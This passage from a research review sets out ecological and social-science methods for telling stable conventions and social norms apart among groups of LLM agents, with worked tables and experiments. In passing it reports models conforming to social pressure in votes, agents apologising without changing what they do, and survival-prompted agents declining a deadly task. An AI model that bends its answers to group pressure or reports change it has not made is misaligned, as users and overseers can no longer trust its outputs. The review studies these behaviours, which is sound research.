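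| A system does not return after a brief disturbance | Add dissenters for a few rounds, then remove them | 3 / 5 / 7 |
| A system jumps at one level as a pressure slowly rises and at another as it falls | Raise and lower a reward within one group | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Identical systems end up in different states by chance | Run the same group many times | 3 / 1 / 1 |

A sudden jump alone does not show hysteresis, so the third test has to follow a single system as conditions change one way and then back, rather than compare separate systems. The system also needs enough time to settle at each level. The test takes so long that ecologists had completed it conclusively only once, with baker's yeast. It is much quicker with agents. Banerjee and Moghaddas have used a version of it, as have De Marzo and colleagues.

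A total can also change gradually while its parts change suddenly. In a lake of uneven depth, plants disappear from the deepest parts first, so the total amount of plants falls gradually even if each spot loses its plants suddenly. A network of agents with several clusters could behave the same way, so researchers should record each cluster separately.

The second test needs disturbances of different sizes, because a group that always recovers may have faced only disturbances too small to push it out of its basin of attraction. The 35 stubborn agents that De Marzo and colleagues added and later removed were enough to push a group out. In the naming game, groups of Llama 3.1 agents failed the first test because they moved to M after starting on Q.

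Researchers can sometimes rule out alternative states without any of these experiments. Paige and colleagues explain that a system can have several stable states only if it contains a positive feedback loop, in which a change reinforces itself. In the lake, more plants mean fewer algae, and fewer algae mean more plants, so the loop is positive even though both of its links are negative. Agents that cannot see one another's choices have no loop between them. But a positive loop does not guarantee a second stable state. The majority game has a positive loop even when β is below 1, where an even split is the only stable state.

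Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found alternative states, compared with three of the nine in the field. Natural variation in the field may prevent such states or just make them harder to detect. A naming game is more like a laboratory experiment than a field experiment, so a convention that is stable there might not be stable on a site like Moltbook.

### States that only look stable

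Most of the 14 inconclusive experiments were too short. Schröder and colleagues count a state as stable only if it lasts at least one complete turnover, in which every original individual dies and is replaced. Otherwise a forest could look stable simply because trees live a long time.

For agents, a reasonable equivalent of a turnover is the time it takes to replace everything in their memories. In a naming game with 24 agents that remember five interactions each, there are 120 memories and each interaction replaces two, so a turnover takes at least 60 interactions, and usually more because the program picks pairs at random. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran each of their groups for 1,600 interactions, or about 200 per agent, which is enough to replace even their longest memory 20 times. The local conventions that remained at the end had therefore outlasted the memories that started them. An agent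 that keeps its whole transcript never completes a turnover, so a pattern may persist only because the agent still has its early history.

One turnover is a minimum, because a system can also pass very slowly through a state that is not stable. Ecologists call this a long transient. The majority formula gives an example. Suppose that β = 1.5 and the preference is 0.15, just strong enough to leave only one stable state, and that everyone starts on the less favoured option:

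| Updates by every agent | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share still on the less favoured option | 84% | 80% | 77% | 73% | 63% | 14% |

These agents have no memory, so each update is a complete turnover. An experiment that stopped after 15 updates would show a large and nearly constant majority for an option that the group was about to abandon. The only sign would be a slow decline, which random variation would easily hide in a small group. Starting other groups at 60 or 70 per cent would help reveal the instability, because they would also move away from the less favoured option instead of returning to 80 per cent.

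Paige and colleagues report an argument by Fukami and others that transient states may matter more than final states if they last as long as anyone cares about. That could well be true of agents. If a team of agents works together for a week, a convention that would collapse after a month is stable enough in practice, but the team's operator should not expect it to survive a longer project.

### Who or what arrives first

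In ecology, a priority effect occurs when the order in which species arrive changes which of them can establish themselves. Ecologists test for this by introducing the same species in different orders. Schröder and colleagues add that every species must have at least one chance to invade, and that the final community must resist invasion by every species it lacks. Otherwise two communities may differ only because some species have not arrived yet. Alternative communities appeared in two experiments with three species each but not in one with seven, so more species do not necessarily mean more outcomes.

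With agents, a researcher can vary when options or the agents themselves arrive. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave some options a head start. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol saw the titles and abstracts of all 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and chose which to read in full. Each agent also saw how often earlier agents in its community had chosen each article.

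Chupilkin picked 20 papers of middling popularity and formed ten pairs of ten-agent communities. In one community of each pair, a random half of the papers started with a count of five and the other half with zero. In the other community, the counts were reversed. Agents chose a paper 60 per cent of the time when it had a head start and 14 per cent when it did not. The gap did not fade, measuring 43 percentage points among the first five agents and 48 among the last five.

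Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the correlations from the song experiment, where Hashemi and colleagues could not fully separate a song's early lead from its appeal. But the head start was artificial, because the first agent saw ten papers with five selections each and 104 with none, and those 104 included papers that nearly every agent would normally choose. In real communities, early choices mostly go to papers with wide appeal, so luck matters less.

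Chupilkin's other experiment tested the effect of luck in five communities of 100 agents that saw real rather than artificial counts. If a paper was 10 percentage points more popular than expected among the first ten agents, it was about 3 points more popular among the other 90, compared with 0.2 points in five communities where agents saw no counts. Early choices therefore changed the results for individual papers, but the overall ranking was almost the same with and without counts, with a correlation of 0.95.

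Neither experiment tests whether a paper added late can still become popular. A researcher could add a new paper after 50 agents have chosen and compare its success with that of the same paper when available from the start. The researcher could also vary the order of agents by letting ten Claude agents choose before ten Gemini agents in some communities and after them in others.

### Warning signs before a switch

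A lake or a group of agents may give some warning before it changes state. Suppose that *x*(*t*) is a group's distance from its stable state at step *t*, such as the difference between the current share of agents using M and the usual share. For small distances, a simple model is

*x*(*t* + 1) = λ*x*(*t*) + noise

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step. As the group approaches a tipping point, the pull back towards the stable state often weakens and λ rises towards 1. Ecologists call this critical slowing down.

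A higher λ also makes the group vary more. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and *V* the long-run variance of *x*. Multiplying *x* by λ multiplies its variance by λ², and the new noise adds σ². Since the long-run variance is the same at every step, *V* = λ²*V* + σ², which gives

*V* = σ²/(1 − λ²)

| λ | Deviation left after five steps | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33 |
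| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50.3 |

Successive values of *x* also become more alike, and in this model the correlation between them (the lag-1 autocorrelation) equals λ. A researcher who does not know λ can therefore look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation in a record of the group's behaviour.

The majority game shows both effects. Near an even split, λ is roughly equal to the majority force β, and the group tips to one side once β passes 1. When 100 agents all update at once, the group is typically about 6 percentage points away from an even split at β = 0.5 and about 11 points away at β = 0.9.

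### False alarms and missed switches

These signals can appear and still be useless for prediction. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five beehives that collapsed after an infestation of mites with five treated hives that survived. They tested whether trends in temperature could tell the two groups apart. In the table, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

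| Trend in hive temperature | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The best indicator was a falling mean, which does not measure slowing down. An alarm based on its daily values missed two of the five collapsing hives and went off in all five healthy ones. With more frequent readings, it went off in all ten. Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the same ten hives, so the alarm would probably do even worse on new ones. Temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength, and detecting slowing down can also require a lot of data. In a simulated colony that did slow down before collapse, a year of data gave no lasting signal, and getting one took about 1,600 days of frequent measurements.

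*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with signs of slowing down in 88.2 per cent of students before they dropped out. Judging false alarms would also require the rate among students who stayed, because healthy systems can produce the same trends, as the hives showed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, looked for slowing down among AI agents. Their simulated community runs on GPT-4o, and its agents work in shared factories and die if they run out of resources. The researchers started communities with between 3 and 33 agents and measured the average change in population at each size. This gave a stable population and a lower threshold below which the community tended to die out. They then prompted half of the agents to disregard one human value:

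| Value removed | Gap between stable population and threshold | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The two measures agree, since autocorrelation was higher in communities closer to the threshold. If the autocorrelations were accurate values of λ, the small differences between them would also matter a lot, because a deviation would take 46 days to halve in the unaltered community and 99 days in the one without benevolence. But a population still growing towards its stable size also has high autocorrelation, so some of the difference may come from how quickly the communities grew. Zhang and colleagues measured survival rather than a norm. They also compared communities under fixed conditions, not one community over time, so they did not test whether the signal would have predicted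 a collapse.

A group of agents might switch from one stable state to another without warning. Critical slowing down occurs only when conditions change gradually, but a developer can replace a model overnight, and an edit to a shared instruction file can reach thousands of agents within an hour. Small groups with two stable states can also switch by chance while conditions stay the same.

Agents that always choose the option with the highest payoff may give no warning before they switch, even if conditions change gradually. Suppose that 20 agents are at position 12, as in Qian's experiment, and the bonus for position 0 slowly rises. An agent that strays from position 12 goes straight back as long as the payoff there is higher, so λ stays at 0 until all the agents leave. More capable agents may therefore be harder to predict from λ, because they respond to payoffs more precisely.

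Researchers who run their own agents could measure λ directly instead of relying on these indirect signals. They can save a group's state every hundred steps, disturb a copy and time its recovery, without affecting the original group.

### One shared convention or many local ones

To find out whether agents have settled on one convention or several, we need a way to count conventions that does not give a rarely used word as much weight as a popular one. Ecologists use Hill numbers for this, which *Hill numbers for organisms and observers in space* (2026) describes as an effective number of species. If *p*ᵢ is the share of option *i*, the Hill number of order *q* is

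*D*(*q*) = (Σᵢ *p*ᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Order 0 is just the number of options in use. At order 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, so ecologists use its limit, exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ). Order 2 is 1/Σᵢ *p*ᵢ², and gives the most weight to common options. For four words with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1:

- order 0 is 4;
- order 1 is exp(0.940), or 2.56;
- order 2 is 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 1.92.

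If the four words were equally common, all three would be 4. One agent trying a new word raises order 0 by 1 but barely affects order 2, so order 0 is a poor measure of how many conventions a large group has.

The same calculation can separate diversity within groups from differences between them. One first finds the average diversity within the groups (for order 1, by averaging the sums in the exponent), then pools all the groups and calculates their combined diversity. The pooled figure divided by the average within groups gives the effective number of distinct groups. The table shows four equally large groups and four words, using order 1:

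| Pattern | Within groups | Pooled | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group uses the same word | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each group uses its own word | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Every group uses all four words equally | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Each group has a different favourite, with a 0.7 share | 2.56 | 4 | 1.56 |

The last three patterns have the same pooled diversity, although only two of them involve local conventions. In *A system-centered probabilistic formalism linking multiple equilibria and biodiversity*, Nassor, Biermé and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem in ecology, where a pooled list of many ecosystems' possible end states does not show how many states each ecosystem has. In the naming game, if we knew only that 65 per cent of agents across Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 40 populations ended up using M, we could not tell whether 26 populations had agreed on M or every population had split 65 to 35.

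Chupilkin's results allow a calculation with real agents, since the number of different papers chosen is a Hill number of order 0:

| | Within a community | Across five communities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts visible | 53.4 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Counts hidden | 74.8 | 90 | 1.20 |

With visible counts, agents chose from a narrower range of papers, but the communities differed more from one another. Communities also differed somewhat by chance when counts were hidden, with a ratio of 1.20, so the ratio of 1.37 with visible counts should be compared with 1.20 rather than 1. Agents who saw counts also chose 17 per cent fewer papers each, which could itself affect the number of different papers chosen. When Chupilkin reduced every community to the same number of selections, the communities with visible counts still differed more on a measure based on each paper's share of the selections.

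Researchers have used Hill numbers to study what models produce, including factual claims in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) and images in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026). Using them to count conventions among interacting agents seems to remain a proposal. This approach would suit Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's clustered networks, with each cluster treated as a group.

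### One population, one observation

If 1,000 agents in one population all settle on the word M, the population counts as one observation of which word wins. The agents chose M partly because the others did, and another population might have settled on Q. Treating the agents as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence that agents prefer M is called pseudoreplication, a term that the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert popularised in 1984. A researcher would make the same mistake by adding fertiliser to one pond, measuring 500 fish in it and claiming 500 tests of the fertiliser.

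Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how much this matters for agents. Groups of eight copies of a Qwen model discussed how to divide a budget for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy filled in a short personality questionnaire that had nothing to do with budgets. The table shows how far their answers moved, added up over five traits:

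| | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Instructions and private writing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Instructions and discussion | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that interaction makes the copies stop being independent. The table is weak evidence for this, because writing alone produced most of the change and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Agents can also change a lot without becoming more like the others in their group. The correlation between members of the same group measures dependence more directly, and it ranged from about zero to 0.129.

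Even a correlation of 0.129 matters in large groups. If *n* agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. For eight agents this is about 1.9, so they provide as much information as four independent ones. For 1,000 agents it is about 130, which makes them equivalent to eight independent ones. Adding more groups therefore provides far more information than adding agents to existing groups.

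The number of groups also limits the strength of the evidence. Suppose a researcher runs three groups with a reward and three without, and all three with the reward score higher than all three without. There are 20 ways to divide six groups into two sets of three, and two of them give a result this extreme in one direction or the other. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the groups are. With four groups in each condition, it is 2/70, or about 0.03.

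Repeated runs must also be independent. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) acknowledges that its experimental conditions shared populations and networks, so agreement between them is not replication. Qian's runs with shared random seeds had a similar problem. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work and reports 30 runs of its own simulated forum with different seeds.

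### What each method needs

| Method | Data | Use on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Different starts | Several runs from each starting state | Naming and majority games, simulated communities |
| Recovery from a disturbance | Records before and after, plus undisturbed runs | Majority game; still a proposal for open conversations |
| Slow change in both directions | One continuing group, with time to settle at each level | Beliefs and opinions; still a proposal for rewards |
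| Order of arrival | The same options or agents in random orders | Head starts for papers; late arrivals still a proposal |
| Early-warning signals | Long, frequent records of groups that did and did not switch | Comparison of communities; forecasting still a proposal |
| Hill numbers | How often each group uses each option, from samples of equal size | Claims and images; conventions still a proposal |

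Only the last two methods can work from records alone, so they are the most practical for Moltbook. Even with these methods, researchers could not treat each submolt as a separate population, because agents can move between submolts, and agents in different submolts can follow the same instruction file.

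## Social-science tests for telling a norm from a shared habit

Ecological tests can show that a pattern is stable and depends on history, but such a pattern may still be only a habit. Suppose twenty coding agents share a project, and each leaves a note before it changes a file that another agent wrote. They may do so because of their training, because they all read the same instruction file, because notes prevent clashing edits, or because they expect the others to object if they don't. Only the last reason makes the practice a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

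Transcripts can suggest that a rule exists, and randomising what agents see can show that they got the rule from one another. Rating tasks can show that agents agree about what is appropriate, and records of punishment can show that they enforce the rule. Of these tests, changing what agents expect comes closest to proving that a norm exists, because it shows why they comply.

### Reading transcripts for unexpected rules

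A researcher who counts only notes will miss any rule that nobody thought to look for. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulation by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami in which GPT-4o agents lived near a bar that could become too crowded. The prompt did not include any desire to enter the bar. The agents came to use the same hashtags, which the researchers interpreted as an emergent norm, and some left the bar "for the collective good".

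Shared hashtags could be a fashion rather than a norm, since nobody tested whether agents objected when others didn't use them. GPT-4o may have recognised the El Farol Bar problem, a well-known puzzle about crowding. Shortening the bar's name to "Bar" in the prompt did not change the behaviour, but the model could still have recognised the puzzle from its structure.

Close reading is therefore best for finding candidate rules, which then need testing on other data. A researcher could read half of the runs and write down a rule precisely enough to tell when an agent breaks it, such as "whoever changes a file without a note must restore the old version". Two people could then independently count how often agents follow or break the rule in the other half. They should count actions, because agents may apologise and promise to change without changing what they do, as Anagnou and Salge warn.

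### Randomising ties and exposure

Agents in contact may behave alike because they influence one another, or because similar agents sought each other out, as may have happened on Moltbook. Assigning contacts at random rules out the second explanation. A researcher can also keep the existing contacts and randomise what each agent sees.

*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) takes the second approach with a simulated social network. Each time an agent became active, it saw three posts from accounts it followed. The experimenters varied how many other posts it saw and whether its prompt described how others were behaving, but kept the network and recommendation rules the same. A difference between conditions therefore reflects the information supplied, although reading that a behaviour is common may affect an agent differently from seeing its neighbours do it.

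Randomising exposure within one group can underestimate influence, because unexposed agents may pick up the practice from exposed ones. Suppose a researcher hides the first agent's notes from half of a team, but the other half copies the practice and the supposedly unexposed agents see those copies. To use invented figures, if 80 per cent of the exposed agents and 60 per cent of the others end up leaving notes, exposure seems to add 20 points. But if only 10 per cent do so in a separate team that never saw a note, the real effect is closer to 70. Ferrarotti and colleagues call this problem interference and recommend experimental designs that allow for it. The simplest is to randomise whole teams. They also point out that researchers can replay an interaction between agents with one message changed, which is impossible with people.

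Ferrarotti and colleagues also propose looking for norms with mutual information, which measures how much one agent's output reveals about another's. This measure can mislead in both directions. If two agents copy the result of the same coin toss from a web page, their mutual information is one bit, the maximum for a two-way choice, although neither influences the other. If both always leave notes, their mutual information is zero because their behaviour never varies, even if each would stop as soon as the other did. The measure therefore misses any norm that agents always follow. To detect such a norm, a researcher has to make one agent break it and see how the others respond.

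### Rewarding people for matching a rating

A norm requires some shared view of what one ought to do. Influence alone is not enough, since fashions also spread from one agent to another. Economists often measure such views in people with a task from *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013). Respondents read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money if their rating for a randomly chosen action matches the most common one in their session. This gives them a reason to report what they think the group would say instead of their own opinion.

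The task is itself a coordination game, in which a shared norm makes one rating the obvious choice.

Krupka and Weber had 199 people rate two versions of a game in which one person decides how to divide $10. In the standard version, the decider starts with all the money and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both people start with $5 and the decider can give or take. The table converts the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1:

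| Decider's and other's final money | Standard version | Rating | Bully version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | give nothing | −0.80 | take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | give $2 | −0.44 | take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | give $4 | 0.14 | take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | give $5 | 0.87 | leave the money alone | 0.93 |

The final amounts in each row are the same, but people rated taking as worse than failing to give. The ratings also helped predict what other people did when they played for real money. Krupka and Weber estimated that players would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately instead of inappropriately.

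Respondents might match on something other than a norm. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because people might have chosen it just because it was in the middle. But König-Kersting (2025), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, found similar answers from more than 1,200 participants whether or not the instructions emphasised the reward for matching. The task can also hide disagreement. If 60 per cent of a group hold one norm and 40 per cent another, everyone who knows this should give the majority's rating.

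### What agreement between copies measures

Researchers have used the task to study what people think of language models. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026), 1,160 people in the United Kingdom rated ways of splitting £10, with either a human or a model making the decision. The ratings measure a norm that people hold about models, so they don't show whether models have norms among themselves.

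*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to giving models the task themselves. It asked models to estimate how appropriate Americans consider 555 combinations of behaviour and place, such as laughing at a job interview, but offered no reward for matching. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average human rating than any of the 555 participants' own ratings were. The comparison favoured the model, because it was estimating an average while people gave their own views. But models also beat the average person in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, where 320 people gave estimates rather than their own views.

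This ability makes the task harder to interpret with agents. Twenty copies of one model could agree, before any of them had joined a team, that changing a file without a note is inappropriate. Models from different companies also share mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.4 out of 9 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 estimated 2.4, perhaps because the models did not account for hymns and scripture.

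The correlations between the errors of the four models that Strimling and colleagues tested ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, averaging 0.49. If the models' errors were equally large, averaging all four would reduce the error only as much as averaging 1.6 independent models. Copies of one model are presumably even less independent. Their answers may also match for reasons unrelated to norms. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates clustered at a few values, such as 6.75 and 7.85, so two copies could agree to the second decimal place just because the model often gives those numbers.

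To separate norms from training, researchers could compare copies with different histories. The ratings below are invented:

| Copies of the same model | Rating of "changing a file without a note" |
|---|---|
| Never on a team | −0.3 |
| From team A, where notes are usual | −0.9 |
| From team B, where notes are rare | 0.2 |

The first row shows what training alone produces, and the gap of 1.1 between the teams shows the effect of their histories. Agents in each team would earn a reward for matching their own teammates. But a newcomer that had read team A's messages might also answer −0.9, as a tourist can learn a local custom without feeling bound by it. The task measures whether agents know a norm, so researchers also need to check whether they act on it.

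### Who punishes, and at what cost

Punishment is evidence of a norm only if agents receive it for breaking the rule, so researchers need to record how agents respond to compliance as well as to violations. In one of the public-goods games, punishment fell on the wrong agents, but a simple count of punishments would have looked like enforcement.

It also matters who punishes. The owner of a changed file may only be retaliating, whereas an agent with no stake in the file has less reason to object unless it cares about the rule. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes separate games for punishment by the affected party and by a third party. In a larger group, several bystanders may see each change, so objections should be compared as a share of the opportunities to object. Suppose that agents change 200 files without notes, and that owners object 30 times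 and other agents 10 times. Bystanders made a quarter of the objections, but if eight of them saw each change, they objected in only 10 of 1,600 opportunities (0.6 per cent), compared with 30 of 200 (15 per cent) for owners.

What an agent gives up to enforce a rule is especially important when studying AI. A person who tells off a stranger risks an argument, but a language model loses almost nothing by writing a complaint. Enforcement is stronger evidence of a norm when the agent gives up points or time on its own task, and a researcher can increase that loss to see when agents stop. If an experiment rewards enforcement, as the one with poisonous berries did, researchers can't tell whether agents would enforce the rule at a loss.

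Agents may comply because they expect punishment, even if punishment is rare. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models can anticipate who will enforce a rule and how. It calls these expectations metanorms, a broader use of the word than Axelrod's. A model could learn such expectations from human writing, so researchers should compare its predictions with what the other agents do.

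Anagnou and Salge propose removing the means of punishment and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. The agents must know that punishment is no longer possible, since otherwise the old threat may still work. If they stop leaving notes, punishment was sustaining the practice. If they continue, punishment may never have mattered, or it may have mattered until the agents internalised the rule. Only a record of the group's past can distinguish these two explanations.

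### Changing what agents expect

Bicchieri's definition suggests a more direct test, which changes what an agent believes others do separately from what it believes they approve of. A researcher could give fresh copies of an agent the same coding task and randomly assign each one two statements. The first says that most, or few, of its teammates leave notes. The second says that most of them think one should leave a note, or that they don't mind. All the percentages below are invented:

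| Share of agents leaving notes | Teammates approve | Teammates don't mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Most teammates leave notes** | 85% | 40% |
| **Few teammates leave notes** | 45% | 35% |

Approval raises compliance by 45 percentage points when most teammates leave notes, but by only 10 when few do. The agents comply mainly when they have both expectations, as Bicchieri's definition requires. If all four figures were near 80 per cent, the notes would be a habit, or a rule that agents follow whatever others think. If the top row were near 85 per cent and the bottom row near 35, only others' behaviour would matter, as with a convention.

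Developers train language models to follow instructions, so an agent may read "your teammates think you should leave a note" as an order. A researcher could check for this by attributing the same opinion to a different team that will never see the work. If compliance rises just as much, the agent is probably responding to the wording and not to its own group's expectations.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, ran a related experiment. They told a model that it was in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. The model had a private preference, and the colleagues it had consulted all preferred the other fruit. The researchers then changed a sentence or two of the prompt:

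| Change to the prompt | Models that voted with their colleagues more often |
|---|---|
| Named instead of secret ballot | 4 of 6 |
| Vote counts in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| Colleagues will keep working with the model | 4 of 6 |
| Colleagues have seen the room | 5 of 6 |

The last change gives the model a reason to think its colleagues are better informed. The other three give it social reasons to agree. Since neither fruit is correct, the results suggest that most of these models respond to social pressure. Llama 3.1 70B did not respond to the third change, but it was already voting with its colleagues every time.

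This is only part of Bicchieri's test. The colleagues said which fruit they preferred, but not how they thought others ought to vote, and a named ballot lets others see the vote but doesn't imply that anyone would disapprove of it. The 120 repeats per condition also add less evidence than they seem to, because Bito et al. set the temperature to 0 or 0.1 for five of the models, so the same prompt would nearly always get the same answer. Asking about 120 different decisions would be much more informative.

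Conformity may also depend on how far the group's answer is from the model's own. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the models tested conformed readily to answers close to their own but hardly at all to distant ones, and that ten other participants were often no more persuasive than five. A test of norms should therefore include a rule that the model would not have chosen alone.

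### Who supplies the stakes?

Anagnou and Salge objected in November 2026 that even a well-designed test may reveal only what the experimenter told agents to care about. They argue that a norm needs a stake, meaning something that agents act as if they care about and that others can affect. In most experiments the prompt supplies the stake, such as units in the donor game or points in the naming game. These experiments can show that agents sustain a norm when given a reason to, but they can't show what agents would treat as binding without one.

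Outside the laboratory, the stakes are often less clear. Anagnou and Salge imagine a purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" that also tries to help the supplier's agent. Nobody has assigned points to either aim, so its choice depends partly on stakes the model acquired in training, which they call emulated stakes. They cite a finding by Laurito and colleagues that language models preferred product descriptions written by language models more often than human raters did, although nobody had rewarded this preference.

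Some of their other evidence is less convincing. In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, agents were told in the prompt that they would die if they ran out of energy. When a task required crossing a deadly zone, compliance fell to 33 per cent in several models. The agents were not told to value survival, but telling them they can die comes close to giving them a stake in it.

One reply is that experiments with people also set payoffs. Anagnou and Salge accept this, but answer that we already know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory. A better reply is that AI agents in use nearly always have instructions from somebody, so an experiment with a company's real instructions may predict its agents' behaviour better than one that tries to remove every outside goal. Supplied stakes also leave many choices open, such as whether to use Q or M in the naming game.

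Anagnou and Salge suggest finding out what agents care about without being told by running the same situation in two versions, one with an explicit payoff and one with wording that leaves the model to decide what matters. The prompt in Bito and colleagues' experiment is like the second version, because it mentions the performance review without telling the model to care about it. Anagnou and Salge also suggest comparing a model before and after assistant training. In the conformity experiment with unanimous wrong answers, this training sharply reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which suggests that the tendency came from the original training text.

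A researcher could also measure how strong agents' stake in a rule is by offering them points to break it. If half of the agents in one team stop leaving notes when offered 2 points, but it takes 20 points in another team, the second team treats the rule as more binding. The number of points would be the equivalent of Krupka and Weber's $5.

### Studying training and interaction together

Psychologists have long debated whether people's behaviour depends more on their character or on their situation. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that research on AI agents needs an "interactionist" approach that studies both. A model's prior knowledge takes the place of character, while the prompt, the other agents and the history of the interaction make up the situation.

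The voting experiment shows why it is necessary to test several models in several situations. GPT-5.1 barely responded to a named ballot but responded strongly to a performance review, while Llama 3.1 8B responded to neither. A researcher who tested only the named ballot would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.1 is indifferent to social pressure. Named ballots also affected four other models, which a test of GPT-5.1 alone would miss.

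Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that interaction matters even among models with the same training, because identical models can reach different collective outcomes. That is true of some naming games, but in others every population chose the same letter, so researchers have to measure the influence of training case by case. One simple test is to erase an agent's memory and give it a new file to edit without showing it any of the team's notes. If it still leaves a note, the team's history cannot be the reason.

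The tests answer different questions, and each has its own typical error:

| Question | Test | Data needed | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a rule that nobody anticipated? | Close reading, then counting in unread runs | Full transcripts and records of actions | Treating talk about a rule as compliance |
| Did agents get the behaviour from one another? | Random contacts or exposure | What each agent saw, in several separate groups | Overlooking indirect exposure |
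| Do they agree about what is appropriate? | Krupka-Weber task | Ratings from groups with different histories and from fresh copies | Treating copies as independent respondents |
| Do they enforce the rule? | Recording punishment, then removing it | Every opportunity to punish, with the cost | Counting free complaints as costly enforcement |
| Do they comply because of what others do and approve of? | Changing the two expectations separately | Behaviour under all four combinations | Mistaking obedience to the prompt for a norm |
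| Where does the stake come from? | Explicit payoffs against open wording; models before and after assistant training | Matched runs of the same situation | Assuming that a prompt without points supplies no stake |
| How do training and interaction combine? | Several models in several situations | Repeated groups for each combination | Generalising from one model or one situation |
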